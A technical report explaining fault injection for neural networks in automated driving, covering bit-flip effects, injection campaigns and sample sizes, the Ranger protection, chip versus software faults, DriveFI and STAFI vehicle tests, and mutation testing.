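For 0.5, *s* is 0, *e* is 126 and *f* is 0, which gives 2⁻¹. In binary, 126 is 01111110. The top exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it raises *e* to 254 and the number to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The last fraction bit is worth only 2⁻²³, so flipping it adds 0.5 × 2⁻²³, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

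| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---:|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Last exponent bit | 1 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

Only one of the 32 possible flips makes the number enormous, and the others change it by 1 at most. The result also depends on the starting number. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 3.0 into almost zero, because that bit is already 1, and turns 1.0 into infinity. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence in ResNet8, a small image classifier. Flipping a given bit had little or no visible effect on accuracy for some activations and sharply reduced it for others.

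Even a noticeable change in one number often leaves the network's answer unchanged. Suppose a network correctly recognises a pedestrian, with logits of 6 for "pedestrian" and 3 for "traffic cone". An activation of 0.5 contributes to the cone logit with a weight of 0.2 and to no other logit. If a bit flip turns the activation into 1, the cone logit rises to 3.1 and the network still reports a pedestrian. If the activation becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸, the cone logit rises to about 3.4 × 10³⁷ and the network reports a cone. With a weight of −0.2, the same huge error would lower the cone logit and the answer would stay correct.

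An error from a fault in an earlier layer passes through more operations that can remove it, such as ReLU or a pooling layer that keeps only the largest of several activations. Chen and colleagues note that most operations in a network preserve order, so larger input errors tend to produce larger output errors. Dangerous faults therefore cluster in the high-order bits, where a flip changes the value most.

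### Running a campaign

An engineer starts a fault injection campaign by choosing a fault model, a description of the faults to inject. A common choice is one random bit flip in one activation while the network processes one image. The engineer then samples a location (layer, position and bit) and a time. For an activation, the time is specified by which image the network is processing when the bit flips. For a weight, the engineer must also decide whether the fault lasts for one image, a batch or the whole test set.

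The network then processes the same image with and without the fault, and the engineer compares the two outputs. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues distinguish three outcomes in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022). A masked fault has no effect on the output. A detected unrecoverable error stops the program or crashes the system. In a silent data corruption, the program finishes normally but produces a wrong output without warning. They call a silent corruption tolerable if the numbers in the last layer change but the detected objects stay the same, and critical if the detections change.

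A crash is dangerous in a moving car, but a separate timer can detect that the program has stopped. A silent corruption gives no such sign, so the car may act on the corrupted output. Rates from the two studies are not directly comparable because the studies differ in what they count. Chen and colleagues count a fault in a classifier as silent corruption only if it changes the answer, so they would treat many tolerable corruptions as masked.

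PyTorchALFI, Gräfe and colleagues' tool for PyTorch networks, automates fault-injection campaigns. Before the run, it draws all the faults and stores them in a table that lists the image, layer, channel, position and bit for each one. If a run uses each of 1,000 images twice, with one fault each time, the tool prepares 2,000 faults. It can choose layers in proportion to their size, so that a layer with half the network's activations receives about half the faults.

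PyTorchALFI can change a weight before the network processes any images. An activation does not exist until the network computes it, so the tool attaches a small function that changes the layer's output as soon as the layer computes it. The tool records the original and altered values, and can run the original, faulty and protected networks side by side. It also saves the table of faults, so an engineer who improves the network can test it again with the same faults.

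TensorFI is a similar tool for TensorFlow, a framework that represents a network as a graph of operations. TensorFI copies the graph and replaces the operations with versions that can corrupt their own outputs.

The result depends heavily on which faults are injected. In one example from Gräfe and colleagues, a single weight fault per image changed the output of VGG-16, an image classifier, in 11.8% of cases. But they flipped only exponent bits, which are 8 of the 32 bits in each weight. If flips in the other 24 bits were all harmless, the rate over all 32 bits would be about 3%.

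### How many injections are enough?

Suppose each injected fault independently has a probability *p* of causing a critical failure. The probability of seeing no critical failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to exp(−*np*), so *np* is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0, and the bound is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 injections without a critical failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of such faults are critical. A bound of one in a million requires 3 million injections without a critical failure.

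Fault injection estimates the probability that a fault causes a failure, so a safety claim also needs the rate at which faults occur. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of ten failures per billion hours from ISO 26262. If 5,000 faults per billion hours reached the network (an invented figure) and the network were allotted the whole limit, no more than 0.2% of those faults could cause a failure. A test of 1,500 injections with no failures would support that claim.

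Campaigns that estimate a rate need more trials. An estimate within one percentage point at 99% confidence requires up to about 16,600 injections, and separate estimates for each layer and bit require more. For activation faults in ResNet8, a standard statistical method needed 740,354 injections and took more than seven hours. Injecting every fault in the test required 9.4 million injections.

Bires and colleagues reduced this to 34,934 injections and 28 minutes. Their method, TreeFI, groups the stored values into ranges in which a given flip causes a similar change. It injects more faults into ranges that are common and whose effect is hard to predict, then weights the results by how often each range occurs. When they checked the estimates against the exhaustive campaign, the errors stayed within the one-point target. The reduction was smaller for the network's weights, where the standard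 method needed 6 to 18 times as many injections as TreeFI.

A margin of error of one percentage point is still coarse for safety work, because it can't distinguish a layer in which 0.5% of faults change the network's answer from one in which 0.01% do.

Random sampling can also miss a small number of very dangerous bits. If 100 bits out of 100 million can cause a disaster, 3,000 random flips have a 99.7% chance of hitting none of them. The 3/*n* bound holds for random faults, but not for an attacker who looks for those bits. The measured failure rate also depends on the images used. Chen and colleagues used only ten inputs per network, all of which the network handled correctly without faults. Thousands of flips can give a precise rate for those ten images but reveal little about an image of a pedestrian at dusk, where the leading logits may be close together and a smaller error could change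 the answer.

### Comparing hardware faults with ordinary mistakes

Networks make mistakes even without hardware faults, so it is reasonable to ask whether a few more caused by faults matter. *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of mistake in 30 image classifiers. The researchers extended TensorFI to handle networks whose layers branch and rejoin, ran each classifier on about 10,000 images, and injected 3,000 random bit flips into layer outputs for both correctly and incorrectly classified images. Between 96% and 99% of the flips left the classifier's answer unchanged.

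For the 25 classifiers trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-100, they also judged whether each mistake would be safety-critical for an automated car. Confusing a bus with an albatross is safety-critical, but confusing it with a cab is not, because the car would brake for either vehicle. On average, 26% of the wrong answers caused by faults on ImageNet were safety-critical, as were 37% on CIFAR-100. These shares were 4.1 and 2.3 times those among ordinary mistakes, respectively.

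The "up to 4 times" in the study's abstract is therefore a ratio of conditional probabilities. It compares how likely a mistake is to be safety-critical, given that the answer is wrong or, for a fault, that the answer has changed. It does not mean that hardware faults cause four times as many dangerous mistakes.

Ordinary mistakes still appear to cause more danger overall than faults do. ResNet50, one of the ImageNet classifiers, gets 25% of images wrong without any fault. If about 6% of those mistakes are safety-critical, as the study's averages imply, the network makes a dangerous mistake on about 1.6% of images. An injected fault changes its answer 1.7% of the time. If 26% of those changes are safety-critical, a fault during every image would cause a dangerous mistake on about 0.4% of them, and real faults are far rarer.

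The study shows that faults cause different mistakes from the ones a classifier normally makes. A classifier that mislabels a baby usually labels it "girl", "boy" or another kind of person. After faults, one classifier labelled a tank as a keyboard, a trout, a clock or an apple. Another changed "police van" to "tench", a kind of fish, in six cases out of ten. One possible explanation is that a fault produces a number so large that it outweighs everything else the network has computed about the image, so the network picks the same few classes whatever the image shows.

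The size of the ratio also depends on how Laskar and colleagues grouped the classes. Only about 30% of their ImageNet images showed things like people, vehicles and large animals, where a mistake could count as safety-critical. If faults made the network choose classes almost at random, the critical share would be a little under 30%, which is close to the 26% they found. They also treated mistaking a flower for a boy as harmless overcaution, but SMIRK's designers would disagree because that kind of mistake causes ghost braking.

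### Range restriction

The worst bit flips produce enormous numbers, so a simple protection is to limit their size. Chen and colleagues' tool, Ranger, runs the network on a sample of its training data (20% in their tests) and records the largest activation in each activation layer. It then adds an operation that lowers any larger value to that maximum.

In the earlier example, suppose the largest activation in training was 6. Ranger cuts the faulty 1.7 × 10³⁸ to 6, and the cone logit becomes 4.1 instead of 3.4 × 10³⁷. The activation is still wrong, but the network outputs "pedestrian" because the pedestrian logit, 6, is higher than the cone logit. This works without detecting the fault or repeating the calculation.

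Ranger also limits the output of some operations that follow an activation layer, such as pooling. Suppose one activation layer has a maximum of 10 and the next has a maximum of 1,000, and a fault in the pooling between them turns a 2 into 1,026. If only the activation layers had limits, the second would reduce the result to 1,000, which is still far too large. Applying the first layer's limit to the pooling as well reduces the faulty value to 10.

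Chen and colleagues ran fault injection campaigns with TensorFI on eight networks, with and without Ranger. In six classifiers, Ranger reduced the average rate of silent corruption from 14.92% to 0.44%. In two networks that steer a car, the rate fell from 23.76% to 2.49%, averaged over several definitions of a serious steering error. A simulated drive would be needed to test whether one wrong steering angle would send a car off the road. Ranger didn't reduce accuracy on fault-free images, and it increased computation by about 0.5%.

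These results are impressive for a protection that adds so little overhead, but Chen and colleagues assumed that ECC protected the memory and that the control circuits had no faults. They also left out the network's last layer, where limiting the values does not help, and suggested duplicating that layer's calculations instead.

Ranger was less successful with one of the steering networks, whose failure rate fell only from 20.42% to 7.35%. That network calculates its angle with a function that can turn a small input error into a large steering error. Chen and colleagues retrained it to output degrees directly and tried a stricter limit, set so that 0.1% of normal activations exceed it. The failure rate then fell from 22.54% to 2.9%, but the average steering error without faults rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees.

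In the master's thesis *Robust Neural Networks*, Morais (2021) tested Ranger under different faults by flipping bits in the processor's registers, which hold the values in immediate use, while two small networks were running. Ranger reduced silent corruption on handwritten digits by up to 69%. On traffic signs and pictures of clothing, it helped one network and harmed the other, and on CIFAR-10 it increased silent corruption by between 3% and 22%. The abstract nevertheless lists Ranger among the methods that consistently help.

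Morais had to rewrite Ranger for another framework and set the limits at the 99th percentile of normal activations, so the thesis did not test exactly the same method. The smaller increases could also be due to chance. But registers can also hold memory addresses and loop counters, and limiting activations can't correct errors in those. The two studies' results may therefore differ as much because of the faults injected as because of the software.

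More recent work has found a clearer limit to Ranger in networks that use 8-bit integers. Many chips use this format, which has only 256 possible values. When engineers convert a network to it, they choose the range of each layer from sample inputs, so every activation already has a maximum. Chen and colleagues tested 32-bit and 16-bit numbers and expected Ranger to work with 8 bits too. But *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that adding Ranger to six integer networks changed nothing, because its limits were the same as those of the number format. That study used deliberately chosen flips, a harsher test than random ones, but *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) gives the same explanation for why Ranger did no better than plain clipping in its 8-bit network.

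### Do software faults represent faults in real chips?

Most of the campaigns described so far change a number inside PyTorch or TensorFlow. When a neutron hits a transistor, the resulting error has to pass through the chip before it reaches any number that the software can access. The chip may mask the error on the way or spread it to many numbers.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran object detectors and a classifier on graphics processors (GPUs) in neutron beams hundreds of millions of times as intense as the natural background. The experiments were equivalent to more than 380,000 years of normal operation. Crashes and hangs were more common than silent corruption in every configuration. When the GPUs ran the matrix multiplications that make up most of a network's computation, a single neutron usually corrupted more than one number in the result, often a whole line or block.

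A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 that share control circuits, so one fault in those circuits can affect the whole group. Error-correcting code (ECC) can't correct such faults. With ECC on, 21% of silent corruptions in the 16-bit version of the object detector YOLOv3 changed what it detected, as did 27% in the 32-bit version.

For an older detector, the paper reports that ECC raised the share of errors that were critical from 8% to 61%, because most of the errors it removed were harmless. It also reports that ECC reduced silent corruption by 21% overall. Even if every error removed was harmless, a 21% reduction could raise the critical share to only about 10%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or mean something else. The finding that ECC leaves many critical errors doesn't depend on these figures.

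They then tried to reproduce the beam results by changing the outputs of individual machine instructions, the same level at which *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injects faults into language models. Single bit flips produced far fewer critical errors than the beam did, but a mixture that also included random values and faults across a whole group of 32 came close. The mixture's rate of critical errors was 3.53 times that of single flips for 16-bit numbers and 8.66 times for 32-bit numbers. It used equal numbers of each type of fault, and nothing shows that real faults occur in those proportions, so some of the agreement may be luck.

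Flipping single bits in software can also overstate the danger. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) injected nearly 42 million faults into ten image classifiers that use 8-bit integers. It flipped bits either in the software's numbers or in a detailed simulation of a systolic array, a grid of small arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbours. The table gives the share of faults that changed the answer for some of these networks.

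| Network | Flips in software | Flips in the simulated chip | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| ResNet50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| Average of all ten | 2.98% | 0.55% | 5.4 |

An engineer can't correct the software results by dividing them by five, because the ratio between the software and chip results varies too much from network to network. GoogLeNet and ResNet50 look equally vulnerable in software, but GoogLeNet is nearly twice as vulnerable on the simulated chip. DeiT-T looks by far the most vulnerable of the four in software, but MobileNetV2 is the most vulnerable on the chip and DeiT-T is second.

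Part of the difference arises because flipping a single bit of a number in software does not represent how the array masks some faults and spreads others. If a fault changes a weight just before the chip multiplies it by an activation of zero, the product is still zero. But a flip in one control signal can make a unit take in its neighbour's running total, and the error then passes to every unit below it in the column.

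The two studies are compatible, although their results seem to conflict. Many faults in a chip never reach the software, which is why Tonetto and colleagues found a lower failure rate. Those that do reach it can corrupt many numbers at once, which is why Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that single flips produced too few critical errors. The studies also used different hardware and number formats, and the simulation covered only the array, not the memory or the processor that controls it.

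Software injection may be unreliable even for choosing between protections. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) compared several software protections against permanent faults. Their ranking changed completely when the faults were injected into machine instructions instead of the application. Software injection can also miss faults that disrupt the program's execution. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) cites a study in which stalls, timeouts and early terminations were more common than losses of accuracy.

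More realistic injection need not take much longer than software injection. Tonetto and colleagues' method was only 6% slower on average, because it simulates the chip in detail only for the small part of the calculation that contains the fault. But it requires a detailed model of the chip, which a company that buys its processors may not have. Such a company could test the finished chip in a neutron beam, but *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) points out that beam tests reveal little about how a fault spreads. An engineer might see the detector miss a pedestrian during the test without learning which part of the chip to protect.

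## What do faults in sensors, data and a whole vehicle reveal?

A fault can change a network's output without changing what the car does. The car acts on a stream of outputs, and other software processes them before the car steers or brakes. To find out which errors matter, engineers inject faults into a complete driving system and watch how the vehicle behaves, nearly always in a simulator.

### Why some errors disappear and others grow

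If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image, it will probably find the person again in the next, a tenth of a second later. Meanwhile, the tracker keeps the person in the car's model of the scene. If the car also has a LiDAR, the sensor fusion software, which merges readings from several sensors, may still report the person. The controller also smooths the commands, so a single bad one barely changes the car's speed.

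In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested two industrial driving systems, Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. They injected 2,400 faults into the graphics processor running DriveAV, flipping one or two bits each time. In 1.9% of cases the fault changed a steering, throttle or braking command, but the car always recovered. Some objects stayed misclassified for up to eight frames without causing harm.

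A vehicle needs time and space to recover from a fault. In one run, a fault corrupted DriveAV's throttle command for 30 consecutive frames, and the car sped up and then braked to compensate. In a run with Apollo, a throttle fault of the same length came when the car had too little time left to stop. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a simulated vehicle coped with a delayed accelerator-pedal sensor during the first 120 seconds of the drive but violated its safety requirements under the same fault between 175 and 375 seconds.

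Errors can also grow because the car's actions change what it sees next. A slight steering error moves the car towards the edge of its lane, where the view is less like the training images, so the next error may be larger. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) calls this the snowball effect.

### Recorded drives and closed-loop simulation

In an open-loop test, the driving system receives a recorded drive that does not react to its decisions, and engineers compare its outputs with what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to the system's commands and generates the next images from the car's new position. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery. These determine whether an injected fault ends in a crash.

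Researchers disagree about how misleading open-loop scores are. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found that these scores matched closed-loop driving even less well than earlier studies had reported. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports a more favourable result for newer scores that take safety into account. Across eight driving systems, the open-loop and closed-loop rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. Two rankings of eight systems can have that correlation even if no system holds the same place in both, for example if first and second place are swapped, third and fourth, and so on down the list. Neither study injected faults, and a system that drives well without faults may still recover badly from them.

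*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that closed-loop results have a weakness too, because they depend on details of the simulator and the controller. It recommends using both open-loop and closed-loop tests.

### Sensors, data, messages and parameters

The simplest sensor fault is a missing image. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the driving software ran on the kind of small computer a car might carry while a simulator supplied the camera images. The table shows how often the car completed each manoeuvre when a given share of the images went missing.

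| Manoeuvre | 1% missing | 2% missing | 5% missing | 10% missing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Turning sharply | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

Each camera delivered ten images a second, so a 10% loss removed about one image per second. This hardly affected a car following another at a steady distance, but it made nearly half of the overtaking attempts fail. A test that included only vehicle following would have made the system look robust.

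Faults can also enter through the training data. In *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework*, Rahal, Ahmed and Samuelsson (2023) present FIUL-Data, a procedure that removes training data in steps of 10%, retrains the model after each step and measures its accuracy on unchanged test data. They tried it on two models, neither of them a neural network, that predict how long a compound takes to pass through a laboratory separation column. On one dataset, one model kept its accuracy until 60% of the training data was gone, while the other's accuracy hardly changed even with 90% gone.

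A second version of the procedure removes only one class of data. For a pedestrian detector, an engineer could remove winter images in steps and count how many people in winter coats the retrained network misses. This would show how much the network depends on those images, but not how a finished network performs on a corrupted camera image, because FIUL-Data changes the training data and not the live input.

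A delayed message is a timing fault, in which every value is correct but old. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing a one-way street with five other cars on it. They altered the list of objects that perception passed to the controller, so the results do not depend on any particular sensor or network. Delaying the list by 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one. At the other cars' top speed of 54 kilometres an hour, those delays put each car's reported position about 4 and 9 metres behind its true position.

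Deleting a car from the list, or adding one that did not exist, raised the odds of a collision about sixfold when the fault involved the first car in the stream. When it involved the third, the odds fell to a quarter of their normal level, probably because of how the cars happened to be spaced in this scenario.

Faulty network parameters differ from all of these because a flipped bit in a stored weight persists, so the next image brings no correction.

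### DriveFI

Randomly injected faults rarely coincide with a dangerous moment. Jha and colleagues made about 5,000 random injections over several weeks without causing a hazard. Their tool, DriveFI, searches for moments when the car is barely safe and for faults that would use up the remaining safety margin.

They call this margin the safety potential, *δ*:

*δ* = *d*safe − *d*stop

Here *d*safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and *d*stop is the distance it needs to stop with the hardest comfortable braking. The car is safe while *δ* is above zero both along the road and across it.

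In one of their examples, a car is driving at 33.5 metres per second (about 120 kilometres an hour) when another vehicle moves into its lane, cutting the margin *δ* from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6. Assuming the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, a gain of 0.3 metres per second adds 2 metres to its stopping distance, which uses up the whole margin. Before the other vehicle moved in, the same gain in speed would have used up a tenth of the margin.

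DriveFI predicts the effect of each fault with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The links follow the flow of data through the driving software, from the objects it perceives, to its commands, to the car's motion, over three successive time steps. Jha and colleagues estimated the probabilities from simulated drives with and without random faults.

To evaluate a fault, DriveFI sets the corrupted variable to its faulty value and keeps the recorded values of everything the fault cannot affect. It then calculates the car's most likely motion at the next time step and uses that to calculate a new stopping distance. The fault is critical if *δ* is positive without it but zero or negative with it.

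The main test used Apollo on three simulated city drives of 2,400 frames each. With 41 types of fault, such as full throttle or a disappearing obstacle, each drive had 98,400 combinations of fault and frame. Simulating all of them for one drive would have taken 615 days. DriveFI picked out 561 critical faults from the three drives in less than 4 hours, and simulating those took about 54 hours more. The paper reports a speed-up of 3,690 times, which compares the 4 hours with the 615 days for one drive. The speed-up is about 760 times if all three drives and the 54 hours of simulation are included.

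Of the 561 faults, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle ahead or strayed 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 frames. They typically occurred when the car first registered a pedestrian, when it began to brake, or in bends with no vehicle ahead to follow. On the drive with no other vehicle in the car's lane, DriveFI found no critical faults. Engineers can use a list of such faults to decide which outputs to protect and which situations to retest after a change.

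### STAFI

DriveFI corrupts the outputs of software modules. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, search for bit flips inside the neural network instead. Their tool, STAFI, tests the open-source driver-assistance system OpenPilot, whose network predicts the car's path and the position of the vehicle ahead. They cite an estimate that such a system has more than 53 billion possible pairs of flipped bits, so random sampling is unlikely to find the few that matter.

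STAFI first uses recorded drives to estimate how much each weight contributes to an accurate path, and shortlists the 100 most important. It then tests bit flips in those weights and keeps the flips that move the predicted path furthest in a chosen direction. A longer path corresponds to unwanted acceleration, and a sideways shift corresponds to unwanted steering.

STAFI times its fault injections using safety measures such as headway time, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. Each simulation starts at 35 miles per hour (15.6 metres per second) with a gap of 50 metres, a headway of 3.2 seconds. STAFI injects an acceleration fault when the headway drops to a threshold such as 2.5 seconds (39 metres at that speed) and the car is still closing in. It injects steering faults when the car is close to the edge of its lane.

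Zhao and colleagues ran 400 simulations of up to a minute each, covering four traffic situations and five types of fault. The table compares STAFI with random flips and with the best of the simpler methods.

| Bits flipped | Moment | Too close to vehicle ahead | Left the lane | Collision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Random, in the 20 most important weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% |
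| Chosen by STAFI | Random | 31% | 68% | 80.5% |
| Chosen by STAFI | Chosen by STAFI | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% |

The abstract reports that STAFI found 29.56 times as many critical faults as the strongest baseline. That figure is the ratio of the summed hazard columns, 118.25% for STAFI and 4% for the baseline. A run counts twice if the car both gets too close and leaves its lane, and the 4% includes a 1% lane-departure rate that occurs without any fault. Subtracting that 1% from both totals would raise the ratio to 39. The collision rates, 85.5% for STAFI and 3% for the baseline, are easier to interpret and support the same conclusion.

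Most of the increase in the collision rate came from choosing the bits. Choosing the moment as well added only five percentage points, although the "random" moments were already limited to a part of the drive when the car was moving fast and was fairly close to the vehicle ahead.

The memory in these tests had no working error-correcting code, which would have corrected or at least detected the two flipped bits. The results therefore apply to a car without such a code, or one that keeps driving after the code reports an error it can't correct.

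### A hit rate is not an accident rate

DriveFI's 82% and STAFI's 85.5% are the shares of deliberately chosen tests that ended badly. They don't measure how likely a car with a fault is to crash, because neither study sampled faults as they occur in use.

Suppose a driving system has 1,000,000 possible combinations of fault and moment, of which 100 are dangerous. A guided search tests 120 combinations and finds 90 of the dangerous ones, a hit rate of 75%. If every combination is equally likely in use, the chance that a fault is dangerous is 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. If one fault reaches the system in every 20,000 hours of driving, the accident rate is

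(1 / 20,000) × 0.0001 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

or one accident in 200 million hours. A better search could raise the hit rate to 100% without making the car any more dangerous. If engineers then fix the 90 weaknesses, the accident rate falls to a tenth of its old value, because 10 dangerous combinations remain.

DriveFI's figures show a similar gap. Its 460 hazards came from 295,200 possible combinations, so a random draw from that list would have hit one about once in 640 tries. Even that is not an accident rate, because the search may have missed some dangerous combinations, and many of its faults set an output to the highest or lowest possible value, which a real chip fault may seldom do.

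Rates from less selective tests also depend on the experimenters' choices. Nascimento and colleagues found that missed detections multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, averaged over tests in which the chance of an error ranged from 1% to 50%. Across all their types of error, a 50% chance of an error multiplied the odds by 8.5, while chances of 1% and 5% had no detectable effect. The average would therefore have been different if they had tested other percentages.

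To estimate an accident rate, an engineer has to weight the results by how often each fault occurs in each situation, and these frequencies are seldom known. Injecting a realistic mix of faults at random can at least provide an upper bound on the rate, through the 3/*n* rule from the previous section.

### Testing a monitor or a fallback

Engineers can use the same method to test the car's protections. They take a fault known to cause a hazard, repeat the run with the monitor on, and check whether the alarm and the response come in time. Guided injection suits this test because it supplies many dangerous faults, whereas random faults would mostly be harmless.

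There can be very little time to respond to a fault. When faults were injected at moments chosen by STAFI, a hazard developed after 3.6 seconds on average, but after only 1.3 seconds for faults that steered the car to the right. If a monitor took half a second to raise an alarm and the driver took another two seconds to respond, the driver could prevent a hazard that developed in 3.6 seconds but not one that developed in 1.3 seconds. The car would need to respond automatically to the faster one.

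A detection rate overstates how well the monitor and fallback protect the car. Suppose engineers inject 200 faults that would all cause a hazard. The monitor detects 180, but only 150 of them early enough, and the fallback prevents the hazard in 140 of those cases. The detection rate is 90%, but the monitor and fallback together prevent the hazard in only 70% of cases. The engineers also need runs without faults to count false alarms, and they have to check that the fallback does not cause a new hazard.

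*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test of this kind for high-level commands. The test injects faulty commands that direct a simulated car to skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted area. It measures whether the monitor detects them in time to recover, how often the monitor rejects valid commands, and when the fallback fails.

Fault injection can also reveal that a protection depends on the part that is broken. Zhao and colleagues report that the corrupted network sometimes delayed or suppressed OpenPilot's own hazard warnings. Other studies assume that the protections work. Jha and colleagues found that 7.35% of the faults in their processor tests made the driving software crash or hang. They expected backup systems to handle these failures but did not test any such systems.

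Like the detectors trained on logits, a monitor developed with injected faults may miss kinds of fault that were absent from its training. For example, a detector trained only on solid, sharp-edged patches over a camera lens could easily miss a thin film of mud. Su, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems*, blocked part of a simulated camera's view and found that object detection got worse. They propose using such results to set up an anomaly detector, but report no detection rates.

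### Simulators and fault lists

Closed-loop results depend as much on the choice of scenarios as on the accuracy of the simulation. Software-only simulators miss the delays that arise when several programs compete for a real car's processor, which is the main reason for hardware-in-the-loop tests. In DriveFI's drives, no vehicle followed the car, and a hazard meant getting too close to something ahead or straying from the lane, so a fault that caused ghost braking could hardly count as a hazard.

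A simulation can also produce effects that are unrelated to the fault. Nascimento and colleagues report that the injected errors brought the car closer to other vehicles. In half of their runs with injection, the simulator decided once, at the start, whether the error would occur, and it occurred in only 18% of these runs on average. Averaged over all of these runs, the closest distance was 1.73 metres shorter than in the normal runs. If the error were the only cause, the distance would have to shrink by about 9.5 metres on average in the affected runs, which is more than the 8.6 metres the car normally kept. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results look more believable, because collisions did not increase when errors were rare.

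Possenti and colleagues found that public datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather and largely neglect faults in hardware, calibration and software. Their toolkit has 94 routines for altering camera, LiDAR and radar data, each with four levels of severity. It labels every altered frame, which is useful for testing monitors. The routines imitate the symptoms of a fault rather than its physical cause, so an engineer still has to check that a real broken sensor produces similar data.

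Combinations of faults are the hardest to cover. A cracked lens can let in moisture, and the condensation then scatters light in a way that neither fault would cause alone. The 94 routines make 4,371 pairs, or about 70,000 with all severity levels included, not counting different traffic situations.

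## How does mutation testing judge the tests of a neural network?

In mutation testing, engineers break a network to find out whether its tests detect the damage, whereas in the last two sections they broke something to see how a network or a car would behave. Mutation testing comes from ordinary software, where it is easier to follow.

### Mutants of ordinary programs

Suppose a program calculates a car's stopping distance by adding its reaction distance (how far it travels while the driver reacts) and its braking distance. A mutation tool changes the plus to a minus, producing a mutant. If the only test uses a reaction distance of 10 metres and a braking distance of 0, both versions give 10, so the mutant survives and the programmer learns that the test is not enough. A second test, with distances of 10 and 20 metres, kills the mutant because the original gives 30 and the mutant gives −10.

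Some mutants behave exactly like the original. Suppose a program compares two numbers and returns *a* if *a* > *b*, and otherwise *b*. Changing > to ≥ matters only when the numbers are equal, and then both versions return the same value. No test can kill such a mutant, which programmers call an equivalent mutant. Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*, therefore leave equivalent mutants out of the mutation score:

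mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

In the earlier example, a test set killed 40 of 50 mutants. If five of the mutants are equivalent, excluding them raises the score from 80% to 89%. Equivalent mutants are hard to find because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Many tools divide by the total number of mutants, which makes the tests look worse than they are.

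Trivial mutants inflate the score. If a change makes the program crash at once, every test kills the mutant. If 30 of the 50 mutants are trivial, even a single careless test scores at least 60%.

### Training the same network twice

Ordinary mutation tools are poorly suited to the program that trains a network. Such a program is mostly a short series of calls to a software library, and *DeepMutation* notes that even a slight change often makes it crash or produce an obviously bad network, so these mutants are trivial. The tools also leave the training data unchanged, although the network gets most of its behaviour from the data.

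The rule for killing a mutant does not work either. Training usually starts from random weights, so the same program and data produce a slightly different network each time. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MUFF*, trained a digit classifier 20 times and applied a mutation that removes a layer. In this classifier the mutation could only remove dropout layers, which do nothing after training, so the 20 "mutants" were in effect unchanged. On about 1% of the training images, some of these networks were right and others wrong.

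That is roughly 600 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. If one different answer were enough to kill a mutant, a large test set could "kill" an unaltered network.

### DeepMutation and MuNN

In 2018, two research groups proposed mutation operators (rules for making mutants) designed for neural networks. The table lists those in *DeepMutation*. The first two rows are pre-training mutations and the other three are post-training.

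| What changes | Operators |
|---|---|
| Training data | Duplicate, mislabel, remove or reorder examples, or add noise to them |
| Training program | Remove a layer, add a layer, or remove a layer's activation functions |
| Weights | Add random noise to some of the weights |
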